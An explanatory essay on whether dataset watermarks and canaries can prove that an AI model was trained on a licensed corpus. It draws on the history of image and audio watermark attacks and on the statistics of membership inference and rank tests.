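# Dataset watermarks as proof of training on a licensed corpus: what carries over from digital watermarking

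## What a dataset watermark is and what it is meant to prove

A dataset watermark is a secret mark that the owner of a collection of texts or images adds before releasing it, so that a model trained on the collection shows a trace the owner can test for. The owner keeps the secret and later queries any model that may have been trained on the collection. If the model's behaviour matches the secret more closely than chance would explain, the owner has evidence that the marked data was used in training. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes two groups that could use such a test: owners of proprietary data, and makers of benchmarks, whose questions lose their value once a model has trained on them.

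Dataset watermarking comes from digital watermarking, which hides marks in pictures, sound and video. *Information Hiding*, an early survey of that field (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1999), reported two publications on the subject in 1992 and 103 in 1998. Engineers have spent three decades hiding such marks, removing them and forging them. How much of that experience applies to AI training depends on how closely a trained model resembles a copied picture.

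### A publisher and two developers

Suppose a publisher licenses 10,000 articles to an AI developer, the licensee. The contract lets the licensee train its own models on the articles but forbids it to pass them on. A year later, a second developer, which has no contract with the publisher, releases a model that finishes sentences from the articles and repeats details few other outlets printed. The publisher wants to know whether the second developer trained on the articles and, if so, where it got them. Licences of this kind are already in use. The discussion site Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) against the AI company Perplexity and three data-scraping services names OpenAI and Google as companies that have signed agreements for access to Reddit's data.

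The model's apparent knowledge of the articles is weak evidence that the second developer trained on them. Other people may have quoted or summarised the articles, and the developer may have trained on those texts instead. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) note in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* that a text's presence in the training data is often neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to produce a given output. A planted mark is meant to provide better evidence than a resemblance between the model's output and the articles.

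### How a model takes in text, and what it gives back

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then uses the preceding tokens and its parameters, which are adjustable numbers (billions of them in large models), to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

Training scores those predictions against real text. The score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it gave one hundredth, the loss is about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch of text. An article leaves behind small changes to parameters that millions of other documents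 have also changed.

Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous general corpus. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset chosen for some task and, as Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) points out, does not need the original corpus. The stage greatly affects what share of the training data the publisher's articles make up. At a thousand tokens each, its 10,000 articles total ten million tokens, which would be a tenth of a fine-tuning set of a hundred million tokens and a millionth of a pretraining corpus of ten trillion.

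Once training ends, the second developer does not have to show anyone its corpus. The publisher can still prompt the model and read its answer, which the model generates one token at a time from its predicted probabilities. Some interfaces also return these probabilities, so the publisher can enter one of its own articles and see the probability the model assigns to each successive token. The detector that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use needs these probabilities because text generated freely by a model trained on only a little watermarked text carries too weak a signal to detect reliably. They acknowledge that this access is expensive when every token takes a separate call to a commercial service.

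Many commercial assistants search the web while answering and place what they find in the prompt. An article can then appear word for word in the answer even if no one trained the model on it.

### Marks, keys and canaries

A digital watermark is a hidden change to an image, recording or text that a detector with a secret key can find later. In the general scheme given by Petitcolas and colleagues, an embedding algorithm takes a picture, a mark and a key, and returns a picture that looks the same. A detection algorithm takes a suspect picture and the key, and returns either the mark or a measure of confidence that the mark is there.

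Patchwork, one of the methods in their survey, uses a key to start a random number generator, which picks out many pairs of pixels. The embedder makes one pixel in each pair slightly brighter and the other slightly darker. The average brightness of the picture stays the same, and a viewer notices nothing. A detector needs the key to know which pairs to compare. In a marked picture, it finds that the pixels chosen for brightening are, on average, brighter than their partners.

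The key is the secret random choice that determines which mark is inserted and what the detector checks for. The method itself can be public. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the rule that cipher designers should assume the enemy knows the method and rely on the key alone. Petitcolas and colleagues think this rule applies especially to marks intended as evidence, since using them in court implies disclosing how they work.

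A fingerprint is a mark that differs in each recipient's copy of a work. Unlike an ordinary watermark, which identifies the owner, it identifies the customer who leaked the work. If the publisher had sold its articles to five licensees and marked each licensee's copy differently, those marks would have been fingerprints.

The owner of a watermarked dataset looks for the watermark's effect on a model. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' setup, Alice owns some documents and suspects that Bob will train a model on a corpus that mixes them with other text. Before Bob can access them, she paraphrases them with a model whose word choices are biased by a secret key. The paraphrases keep the sense and style of the originals. After Bob releases his model, Alice measures whether its predictions show the same bias.

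In the running example, Alice is the publisher and Bob is the second developer. Alice's null hypothesis, the assumption that her test tries to reject, is that nothing in Bob's training set carries a mark made with her key. The test yields a p-value, the probability of a score at least as high as the one she observed if that assumption were true. When the p-value falls below a threshold, she rejects the assumption and concludes that Bob probably trained on her data.

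A canary is random content that someone inserts in a corpus only to test whether a model learned it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, suggest that a news site could add a random nine-digit identifier to each article. The site would later check whether the model assigns that number a higher probability than the other numbers the site could have drawn. A canary is added to the article, whereas the mark in a paraphrase lies in the article's wording. Zhang and colleagues treat canaries and watermarks as separate methods, but both depend on a random secret planted before release, and a canary that an owner plants to prove training is a dataset watermark in the broad sense. *DIPBox* (2026), a framework for auditing dataset use, defines "dataset watermarking" more narrowly, as the use of backdoor-like samples, which are training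 examples that teach a model a secret response.

Membership inference tries to guess from a model's behaviour whether given data was in the training set, for example because the loss on that data is suspiciously low. When the test covers a whole collection, researchers call it dataset inference. The data is usually unmarked, and because nothing has to be planted before publication, the method appeals to a publisher whose archive has been online for years. The statistical difficulty is knowing what the loss would have been if the developer had left the data out.

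Two other technologies have similar names. Companies that run language models can watermark the text those models generate, so that a detector can later examine a piece of text and recognise it as machine-made. This output watermark is easy to confuse with a dataset watermark because the paraphraser in Alice's scheme uses one for a different purpose. A developer can also watermark a model itself to recognise a stolen copy, but that protects the developer's property, while a dataset watermark protects the property of the people whose data the developer used.

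### Trap streets

People planted false information to detect copying long before computing. Publishers of logarithm tables in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries put deliberate errors in the last digits, and vendors of mailing lists add bogus entries to catch customers who resell the lists. Mapmakers draw nonexistent streets, known as trap streets.

One such case, like the publisher's, began with a licence. In *Virtual Map (Singapore) Pte Ltd v Singapore Land Authority* (Tan, 2008), Singapore's High Court ruled on the case of a mapping company that had licensed street and address data from the Land Authority under seven agreements. The Authority ended the agreements in July 2004, but the company went on selling maps, which it said it had made afresh from satellite images and a car with a GPS receiver. The maps contained a temple that the Authority had invented, two other buildings that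 did not exist, and a short road that had never existed. The leader of the company's mapping team testified that the road lay in a restricted area where his surveyor could not go.

The evidence of copying also included details the Authority had not planted. The company's maps repeated a genuine mistake in a road arrow outside a courthouse, and 58 address points had coordinates identical to the Authority's. The judgment calls all of these details "fingerprints", a looser use of the word than the one above for marked copies. The company lost its appeal.

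### Three claims a positive test might support

If the publisher's test on the second developer's model is positive, the publisher might want to conclude that the marked text was in the training data, that it came from the licensed copy, and that its use breached the licence. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and the Singapore judgment dealt with the corresponding questions separately. The phantom buildings and the other shared details were evidence of copying. The licence agreements established that the company had access to the data, so the company had to explain the similarities. Whether it could keep using the data after July 2004 depended on the contracts. The company argued that no express term obliged it to delete anything. Tan replied that the absence of such a term did not give it a licence to continue, and warned against confusing contractual obligations with copyright.

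The publisher is in a harder position because the developer it suspects was never its licensee. If the marked articles also appear on the publisher's website, the second developer could have collected them there, and the licensee would be blameless. The publisher can use the mark to trace the articles to the licensed copy only if no other copy carries it.

Reddit's suit against Perplexity shows how a planted text can indicate how a company obtained text but reveal little about training. According to its complaint, Reddit made a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity's question-answering service returned the contents. Reddit likens the post to a marked banknote and infers that someone had scraped Google's results pages. If the account is right, that is decent evidence of where the text came from, but not that anyone trained a model on it, because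 a service that looks things up as it answers would behave the same way. Perplexity has replied that it "doesn't train foundation models", a statement quoted in Banner Witcoff's *Reddit Sues Perplexity Alleging Illegal Scraping of Google Excerpts* (2025). Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* nevertheless describes the suit as one about data sold for training. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss the case, without deciding the facts.

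Breach is even further removed from what a detector measures. The second developer signed no licence, so it cannot have broken one. The licensee may have broken its own licence by handing over the articles, but a test on the second developer's model would not establish that without evidence of how the developer got them. The publisher would have to rely on copyright or some other law against the second developer, and Creative Commons notes that countries differ on whether and how they allow copying for training. A positive test on the licensee's own model would not show any wrongdoing, because the contract allows the licensee to train on the articles.

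### The argument from digital watermarking

The case for trusting dataset watermarks by analogy with older marks rests on four premises. If all four held for training, removing the mark would not be worthwhile for a thief, the owner could look for it in the right place, and a positive result would be unlikely to come from chance or from someone else planting the mark.

1. Removing the mark destroys the value of what was taken. Petitcolas and colleagues define a robust mark as one that nobody can feasibly remove or make useless without destroying the object too. Designers usually aim for this by placing the mark in the parts of a picture or recording that matter most to the eye or ear. A film pirate has to end up with a film that people will pay to watch, and this limits how roughly the pirate can treat the copy. The limit is the value constraint. Applied to the running example, it means that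 the second developer could not clean the mark out of the 10,000 articles without losing whatever made them worth training on.

2. A detector with a secret key can bound false alarms. The owner draws the key at random, so material that has never been in contact with the key has no reason to agree with it. Take the nine-digit identifier that Zhang and colleagues propose. There are a billion possible numbers. If the model and its training data are independent of the publisher's draw, the true number is equally likely to fall anywhere when the publisher ranks all billion by how probable the model finds them. The chance that it lands in the top thousand is at most one in a million, whatever the model is and however its developer trained it.

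3. Only the key holder could have placed the mark. A mark that fits the publisher's key must then have come from the publisher, and nobody else could have planted it to incriminate the second developer. *Leave No TRACE* (2025), which proposes a dataset watermark for detecting fine-tuning, builds a related demand into its design: the test should give a significant result only if the suspect model was trained on data rewritten with that owner's private key.

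4. The detector examines the very thing that was taken. In the scheme that Petitcolas and colleagues describe, the suspect picture itself goes into the detector. The Land Authority could likewise open the company's online map and find the phantom temple on it. For the publisher, the thing taken is a set of articles in a training corpus, and the thing within reach is a model that answers queries. The premise carries over only if the model's answers can stand in for the corpus.

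## How marks in images and sound survive or fail under attack

Spread-spectrum marking best supports the claim that a thief cannot remove a mark without ruining the picture. It splits a mark into many changes, each too small to notice, and places them in the parts of the picture that matter most to a viewer. Cox, Kilian and Shamoon (2006), in *Method and system for inserting a spread spectrum watermark into multimedia data*, describe a version that the electronics company NEC first applied to patent in 1995.

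### A mark spread over a thousand coefficients

The method first rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient, a number that gives its strength. Low-frequency patterns make up the broad areas of light and shade, and high-frequency patterns supply the fine detail. Embedding the mark then takes four steps.

1. Software ranks the coefficients by size and selects the largest, say 1,000 of them, leaving out the one that sets the average brightness.
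2. It draws 1,000 random numbers, w₁ to w₁₀₀₀, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These numbers are the mark, and the owner keeps them secret.
3. It replaces each selected coefficient xᵢ with xᵢ(1 + αwᵢ), where α sets the strength of the mark. With α at 0.1, a coefficient typically changes by about a tenth of its value.
4. It turns the altered coefficients back into a picture.

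To test a suspect picture, the owner compares its coefficients with those of the original and works out the numbers w* that would account for the differences. The detector then measures how well w* matches the secret mark w:

sim(w, w*) = (w · w*) / √(w* · w*)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Dividing by the square root cancels the overall size of w*, so a heavily altered picture does not score highly just because the alterations are large.

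If the picture has never carried this mark, the secret numbers are independent of w*. The score then follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the picture contains. A score above 5 would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tests, and a score above 6 about once in a billion.

A picture that carries the mark undamaged should score about √1000, or 31.6. Suppose a pirate adds random noise to the same 1,000 coefficients, with k times the energy of the mark (the sum of the squared changes). The noise is about as likely to raise w · w* as to lower it, so w · w* stays near 1,000. The sum under the square root grows to about 1,000(1 + k), and the score falls to about √(1000/(1 + k)). To bring the score down to 6, the pirate needs 1 + k to equal 1000/36, so k is about 27. Even then, the detector would find the mark about half the time, because the score varies around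 6.

Noise with 27 times the energy has about 5.2 times the amplitude, so with α at 0.1 it would typically change each of the picture's strongest components by half its value. Cox and colleagues therefore expect an attacker to ruin the image before erasing the mark.

### Why the mark goes where the value is

A mark is easier to hide in parts of a recording or picture that nobody notices, but it is also easier to destroy there. If it sits in the last two bits of each sound sample, a pirate can scramble those bits without listeners hearing a difference. Fine detail is also a poor place for a mark, because compression discards much of it and blurring removes it. Cox and colleagues report that their mark survived image compression at a quality setting of 5 percent. A rival scheme that used middle frequencies had been robust only down to about 50 percent.

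Su and Girod (2000) reached a similar conclusion mathematically for an attacker who filters a marked work and adds noise. They found that a mark is hardest to estimate when its power at each frequency is proportional to the original's. A filter then can't suppress much of the mark at any frequency without also suppressing much of the content there.

The recording industry made the value constraint a formal requirement. In June 1997 its international federation, the IFPI, asked for proposals for marking audio. According to Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998), in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, the mark had to leave the sound quality unaffected and carry 20 bits of information per second. It also had to survive:

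- two conversions to analogue and back
- MPEG compression and added noise
- tone-control changes of up to 15 decibels
- a second mark added with the same system

Beyond this list, there was to be no other way of removing or altering the mark that left the recording usable.

Petitcolas and colleagues concluded that any system that tried to meet all these requirements would fail, because a system that was robust enough could not carry enough information. They pointed out that most users need less. For example, a company that audits radio broadcasts only needs a mark that survives ordinary reception.

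### Attacks that misalign the detector

Petitcolas and colleagues based that judgment on their attacks on the marking systems of the time. Several audio schemes hid a mark in the low-order bits of samples chosen with a key. The jitter attack drops or repeats occasional samples. One change in every 500 samples was almost imperceptible, even in classical music, but it made the detector read the wrong positions. A version for pictures deleted some columns of pixels and duplicated others, and it defeated the marking program SysCoP.

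The team also released StirMark, a program that tests marks by imitating the effects of printing a picture and scanning it back in. It stretches, shears, shifts, rotates and bends the picture by amounts too small to notice. The team applied it to a photograph of King's College Chapel in Cambridge that carried NEC's mark, with 1,000 coefficients and α at 0.1. The similarity score fell from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the decision threshold.

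By the calculation above, random noise would need about 70 times the mark's energy to push the score that low, which would spoil the photograph. StirMark pushed the score that low with a practically unnoticeable loss of quality. A slight bend changes many coefficients a lot while hardly changing how the picture looks. The value constraint protects a mark only from attacks that damage the picture enough for viewers to mind, and Petitcolas and colleagues found many that don't. They left open whether any marking scheme could withstand an attacker free to choose the distortion.

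The mosaic attack cuts a marked picture into small tiles and places them side by side on a web page, where a browser displays them as one image, identical to the original down to the pixel. Each tile is too small to contain a readable mark. The team devised the attack against a commercial service whose software searched the web for marked pictures.

Most or all of the mark remains after all three attacks. Even the score of 3.74 is unlikely to be an accident, since an unmarked picture would reach it only about once in 11,000 tests. A detector that undid the distortion could recover much of the signal. Cox and colleagues suggest matching a few points in the suspect picture with the same points in the original, which is enough to reverse a simple rotation or stretch, though not StirMark's irregular bending. For the mosaic, the search software could assemble the whole page before looking for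 a mark. Petitcolas and colleagues thought the harder problem was recognising marks after distortion, and that better detectors might bring progress. An owner who keeps the key can run an improved detector years later on copies already in circulation.

### Robustness and security

A mark that survives all these distortions may still fail against someone who works out the key or gets hold of the detector. A mark is robust if it stays detectable through processing, accidental or deliberate, and secure if it resists an attacker who tries to learn the key or exploit the detector.

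Echo hiding was one of the few schemes to withstand the jitter attack, but its marks could be removed. It stores information in echoes about a thousandth of a second long, which listeners do not perceive as echoes. Petitcolas and colleagues removed the mark, which jitter only hides from the detector, by estimating the echoes from the sound and subtracting them. They did not need the original recording or the echo settings.

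Kerckhoffs' principle puts all the protection in the key, so an owner has to consider how much each marked work gives away about it. Suppose an owner adds the same pattern of numbers to many pictures. A pirate who averages the pictures will find that their contents, which differ, tend to cancel out, while the pattern stays the same. Over 100 pictures, the random variation in content shrinks to about a tenth and the mark keeps its full strength. The pirate can then subtract the estimated pattern from every picture. Designers can make this harder by placing the mark in different coefficients each time. A publisher that marked 10,000 articles with one key would have to ask how much those articles reveal together. (Buyers who pool differently marked copies of a single work pose a separate problem, which affects fingerprints.)

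Access to a detector can also help an attacker remove the mark. In the late 1990s the DVD industry planned to mark films "never copy" and build a detector into every player. Anyone who owned a player could then make small changes to a film until the player stopped detecting the mark. Designers proposed making the detector partly random or slow to run, but Petitcolas and colleagues found neither remedy satisfactory unless the hardware also resisted tampering. The owner of a marked dataset is better placed because it can keep the detector and test suspect models in private.

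Attackers may not need to study the mark. The first attack to circulate on the internet against PictureMarc, a watermarking program bundled with Adobe Photoshop, targeted the program's password check. Users had two-digit passwords, and an attacker with a debugging tool could disable the check and overwrite an existing mark with another. No test of whether the mark survives image processing would have revealed this weakness.

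### The SDMI challenge

The music industry's Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium that wanted music players to screen out pirated songs, invited anyone to try to break six technologies between 15 September and 8 October 2000. Four were audio watermarks. For each watermark, SDMI supplied an unmarked song, the same song with the mark, and a second song with the mark. Contestants had to make the mark in the second song undetectable without changing how the song sounded. They received no documentation or marking software, but they could submit files to a website that told them whether they had succeeded.

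Craver, McGregor and colleagues report in *Reading Between the Lines* that they defeated all four marks. They defeated one before they understood how it worked, by measuring how marking had changed the first song and reversing the same change in the second. They then found that the mark hid its information in rapidly changing echoes, whose delays followed a short, repeating pattern that appeared to be the secret key. That was enough to search the patent records, where they found what looked like the same method. They remarked that Kerckhoffs' principle applies doubly to a patented method.

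They broke two more marks by finding and disturbing the frequencies the marks occupied. They attacked the fourth by varying the timing of the music by less than a thousandth of a second, which misaligned the detector much as jitter does.

It was disputed whether the attacks respected the value constraint. SDMI's expert listeners approved the sound of both attacks on one mark, but the debate over the rest continued. Craver and colleagues were confident they could have refined their attacks with more marked music to study. They also noted that a real pirate would have had more information than SDMI gave them and more than three weeks to work.

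The team had turned down a share of the prize money to keep the right to publish. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* quotes an April 2001 letter in which SDMI's counsel warned them that disclosure could expose them to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts breaking copy protection. Someone leaked the letter, and one website published it with the whole paper.

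The matched pair of songs, one marked and one not, greatly helped the attackers. A publisher that licensed marked paraphrases of its articles but left the originals on its website would give a licensee 10,000 such pairs.

### Convincing a court makes a mark easier to lose

SDMI's marks were meant to control music players. An owner who wants to prove a claim to a judge also needs a very low rate of false alarms. Sion and Atallah (2003) argue in *Attacking Digital Watermarks* that this requirement makes the mark more fragile.

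In their model, every possible version of a work is a point on a plane. The versions close enough to the original to be useful form a disc. A smaller zone within the disc contains the versions that the detector would accept as marked. If the zone covers 3% of the disc, the owner can tell the judge that only 3% of similar works would show the mark by accident. The pirate has the marked work and knows nothing about the marking method. He picks a random point nearby and succeeds if it lands inside the disc but outside the zone.

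At the best distance, the pirate succeeds in about 30 to 35% of attempts when the zone covers 3% of the disc. Shrinking the zone to 1% makes the owner's evidence more convincing but raises the pirate's success rate to 40% or more, because a smaller zone is easier to leave. Sion and Atallah advise owners to place the marked work at the very edge of the disc, so that many random steps away from it produce something useless.

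These percentages apply to a plane, and real works have many more dimensions. Sion and Atallah acknowledge that the pirate's chances might fall towards zero as dimensions are added, but they leave the question open. NEC's mark has 1,000 dimensions, and random noise is a weak attack on it. There is still a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting a damaged mark. A threshold of 3 would produce a false alarm about once in 740 tests, and the mark would stay detectable until the noise had about 110 times the mark's energy. Raising the threshold to 6 cuts false alarms to about one in a billion but lowers that limit to 27 times. The chapel photograph, which scored 3.74 after StirMark, would count as marked at a threshold of 3 but not at 6.

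Sion and Atallah worked on marks for databases, which tolerate much less alteration than photographs do. News articles are similar, since a publisher can vary the wording but not the names and figures.

### Whether any mark can resist every attacker

Twenty years later, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a much more general limit for marks that a generative model places in its own output. They call a mark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without seriously reducing quality. A weak mark withstands only a specified set of changes, such as edits that affect less than a certain share of the words. Their theorem rules out strong marks, even when the owner keeps both the key and the detector secret, if the attacker has two things:

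- **A quality oracle:** a way to score how good any output is as a response to the original prompt.
- **A perturbation oracle:** a way to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Repeated many times, the changes must also be able to carry the output across the whole range of good responses.

The attacker repeatedly makes small changes to the marked output, keeping each one only if the quality has not dropped. After enough steps, the output is close to a random draw from all the good responses, so it no longer depends on the starting point and is practically independent of the key. The detector will then flag it only about as often as it flags unmarked material, a rate that an owner who wants reliable evidence has made very low. As in Sion and Atallah's model, lowering the false alarm rate gives the attacker more outputs that the detector will not flag.

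The assumptions can fail. If a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, the attacker has no other good answer to switch to. But the owner cannot mark that answer either, because marking also requires a choice among good answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the attack is usually possible wherever marking is. They justify assuming a quality oracle by observing that judging an answer is generally no harder than writing one, and they expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

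The attack lowered the average detection scores of news text generated by Llama 2 and marked with three different schemes from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. All three final averages were below 1.645, a level that unmarked text exceeds 5% of the time. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, slightly preferred the original texts to the attacked ones, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1. Those averages cover only the texts from which the attack had removed the mark. The same approach worked against two schemes for marking images.

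The attacker in *Watermarks in the Sand* may replace a marked essay with a different essay that would earn the same grade, and Zhang and colleagues stress that their attack does not preserve meaning. Someone who wants to pirate a particular film cannot substitute another film of equal quality. Zhang and colleagues accept that a mark may be able to survive if the remover has to stay within a fixed distance of the original. How far the theorem threatens a mark in licensed articles therefore depends on whether whoever took the articles wanted the particular facts they report or merely a supply of good prose.

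### Removal with generative models

Image generators have since made removal much easier. In 1997, an attacker who destroyed the detail that held a mark had nothing to put in its place, but a generator can supply new detail that looks just as natural. In a regeneration attack, the attacker adds noise to a marked picture and has a model rebuild a clean one, which removes the mark along with the old detail. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, rebuild only the pixels that matter most to the mark. They report that this consistently defeats several of the best current schemes and damages the picture less than earlier attacks did.

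These attackers need to know little about the mark. *MarkNull* (2026) presents an attack that uses a public image model, needs no access to the marking system, and is meant to run on consumer hardware. It targets both marks added after a picture is made and marks built into the generator. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) shows that adding a second mark can erase the first or drown it out. This matches or outperforms other leading attacks and degrades the picture less. In 1997, the IFPI had asked for marks that survived a second marking with the same system. Adding a second mark also leaves the picture carrying someone else's mark, which can make its ownership unclear.

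Removing a mark can still leave signs that the picture was altered. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) examined six recent removers, including the one from *Watermarks in the Sand*. For each remover, they trained a separate detector to recognise its output. Every detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures, at a setting meant to flag 1% of ordinary pictures. They also checked whether 750 outputs from five of the removers had lost the mark, stayed close to the original and escaped the detector. Only one picture met all three conditions.

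Goonatilake and Ateniese trained their detectors on labelled examples from the remover each was meant to detect, so the results do not show how well a detector would recognise an unfamiliar remover. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, a remover could leave no trace. When they altered one remover's outputs specifically to evade its detector, 99.97% went undetected, but a newly trained detector distinguished the altered outputs from clean pictures perfectly.

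The traces left by removing a watermark can expose a pirate who publishes the cleaned picture, but they do not identify whose mark was removed. They are less useful against a developer who cleans pictures and trains a model on them, because the developer can keep the cleaned pictures private, so a forensic detector cannot examine them.

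## When a detected mark is evidence of training

The second premise of the analogy is that a detector with a secret key can bound its false-alarm rate. For a dataset watermark, this must hold when the detector tests a model.

### Choosing the error rate first

The designer of an image detector picks an acceptable false alarm rate and derives the threshold from it. Scores for pictures without NEC's mark follow a known normal distribution and exceed about 4.75 once in a million times, so a designer who accepts one false alarm in a million sets the threshold there. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's described an audio detector that works the same way. It compares the averages of two groups of frequency coefficients. Because the groups are large, the standardised difference between the averages is close to normally distributed when the recording carries no mark.

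Engineers can check such a formula against real recordings, because unmarked recordings are plentiful. In *Statistical Model and Experiment of Reliability in Detecting Multi-bit Watermark*, Nakamura, Tachibana and Kobayashi compared the error rates their model predicted for an audio watermark with the rates they observed. A publisher can't make the same check, because it can't collect copies of the second developer's model that differ only in that they weren't trained on the publisher's articles.

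The publisher still needs to know the test's false-positive rate, the probability that it flags a model not trained on the marked data. The publisher can try to work out how the score would vary across training runs, or it can choose the mark at random and work out how the score would vary across marks.

### Why ordinary membership inference has no known error rate

Membership inference on unmarked articles has to take the first route, and Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the nine-digit identifier, argue that it cannot succeed against a commercial model. They define the null hypothesis with a thought experiment in which a developer has collected a corpus that includes the articles and flips a fair coin. The developer trains on the whole corpus if the coin lands heads and removes the articles first if it lands tails. The false-positive rate is the probability that a model trained without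 the articles still tests positive.

Researchers in a laboratory can estimate how often the mark would be detected in a model trained without the articles by training many such models. Outsiders cannot do the same for a commercial model because they do not know what else is in the developer's corpus or exactly how the developer trains. Even if they did, retraining a large model many times would cost too much.

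Many researchers have therefore compared the model's loss on the suspect articles with its loss on other documents that it cannot have seen. If the articles score better than 99% of those documents, reporting a false-positive rate of 1% would be unjustified, because that figure describes how one model's scores vary between documents. Suppose that a model not trained on a certain article has a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, depending on luck in training, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen article. If we infer training whenever the loss is below 0.5, we will be wrong about that article half the time, yet the false-positive rate estimated from the other articles will be zero.

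The comparison documents may also differ from the suspect ones in ways unrelated to training. Comparison documents are often published after the developer stopped collecting data. They mention newer events, which alone may make them harder for a model to predict.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia, a family of models trained on a public corpus, the Pile, to demonstrate the problem. The paper examined a membership test that looks at the least expected words in a passage. The test's score is the chance that it ranks a training passage above an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The test had scored about 0.7 at telling Wikipedia articles from before 2023, which were in the training data, from later ones, which were not. When the training and unseen articles came from the same period, the score fell to about 0.5. When the researchers instead compared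 the later articles with pre-2023 articles that Pythia had never trained on, the score returned to 0.7, so the test had been detecting the age of the articles.

Using documents from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference but creates other problems. Zhang and colleagues point out that the official cutoff date may be inaccurate, and that a developer may have copied a particular website long before that date. A publisher that tests only articles from the month before the cutoff could therefore miss a developer that copied ten years of its archive.

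### Drafts, blog posts and Harry Potter

Maini and colleagues proposed an author's unpublished drafts as a better comparison for dataset inference. Their method combines 52 membership scores, learns which ones are useful for the given text, and compares up to 1,000 suspect passages with unpublished ones. It detected the training data from all 20 parts of the Pile, with no false positives at a p-value threshold of 0.1. The method assumes that the suspect and unpublished passages come from the same distribution. But a finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model may assign the article a higher probability without having trained on it.

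Even random selection may not prevent false positives. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled one blogger's posts and trained a model on some of them. They then ran dataset inference on two groups of posts left out of training. The test should have found no difference between the groups, but it wrongly reported training in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to each post having its own topic and vocabulary. Passages from one post resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent evidence will overstate its certainty.

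Publication causes a further problem because it changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer removes every excerpt of the books from its corpus but keeps Wikipedia. Its model will still assign a higher probability to the text of the first book with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because the remaining training data mentions Harry Potter so often. A membership test would count this as evidence of training on the book. To measure the false-positive rate correctly, someone would have to change the name to Leo Osborne across the web, undo Harry Potter's influence on popular culture, and retrain the model.

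### The rank test

A random mark that carries no useful information avoids these problems. Zhang and colleagues' identifier relies on a ranking test that earlier researchers used to study memorisation. If the publisher uses a six-digit number instead, the set X of possible marks has a million members.

1. Before publication, the publisher draws one number x from X, with every number equally likely, and adds it to the articles.
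2. Once the suspect model is available, the publisher measures the model's loss on every number in X.
3. It gives each number a rank, which is how many numbers, including itself, have a loss no higher than its own.
4. It accuses the developer if x has rank k or better, where it fixed k in advance.

If x is independent of the model, the probability of a false accusation is at most k/|X|, where |X| is the size of the set.

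To prove this, take any fixed model f and let T be the set of numbers with rank k or better. Consider the number in T with the highest loss. Every number in T has a loss no higher than that, so its rank is at least the size of T. But its rank is also at most k, so T contains at most k numbers. Since x is equally likely to be any member of X, whatever the model, the probability that x is in T is at most k/|X|. The same limit applies to every model the developer might have trained, so it also applies to the average over all of them:

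Pr(rank of x ≤ k) = Σ Pr(f) × Pr(x is in T, given f) ≤ Σ Pr(f) × k/|X| = k/|X|

With k set at 10, the bound is 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. The model may behave strangely on a few numbers, but the publisher is unlikely to have drawn one of them. (The same reasoning covers the watermark keys that, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues found, score high even on some clean models.)

When there are too many possible marks to test them all, the publisher can rank the true mark among a random sample of alternatives. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) does this with random strings and with lookalike characters. The sample size limits the strength of the evidence. With 1,000 marks, including the true one, the p-value can be no lower than 1 in 1,000, even if the true mark ranks first.

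### Counting the tests

A publisher that checks 50 models for each of 20 marks runs 1,000 tests. If each test has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the probability of at least one false accusation is at most 1,000 times that, or 1 in 100. This bound holds even if the test results are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

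Each test would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 million to bring the overall rate back to 1 in 100,000. Six-digit numbers cannot reach that rate, because even the chance of ranking first by luck is one in a million. The nine-digit identifier can reach it if x ranks in the top ten.

Wei and colleagues often express the result as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the true mark's loss and the average loss for the alternatives. They consider a score of 4 extreme enough for most uses that involve multiple tests. If the losses are normally distributed, a clean model would reach 4 in the direction that suggests training about once in 32,000 tests. Over 1,000 tests, the chance of at least one such false positive is at most about 3%, which is still high for an accusation in court.

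The count has to include the publisher's unreported tests and every alternative scoring method it tried. Zhang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to prompts that make a model reproduce a passage word for word. If the publisher tries P prompts and U continuations would have been about equally plausible, the chance of an accidental match is at most roughly P/U. A long, unusual passage makes U enormous, so exact reproduction can be strong evidence even without a planted mark.

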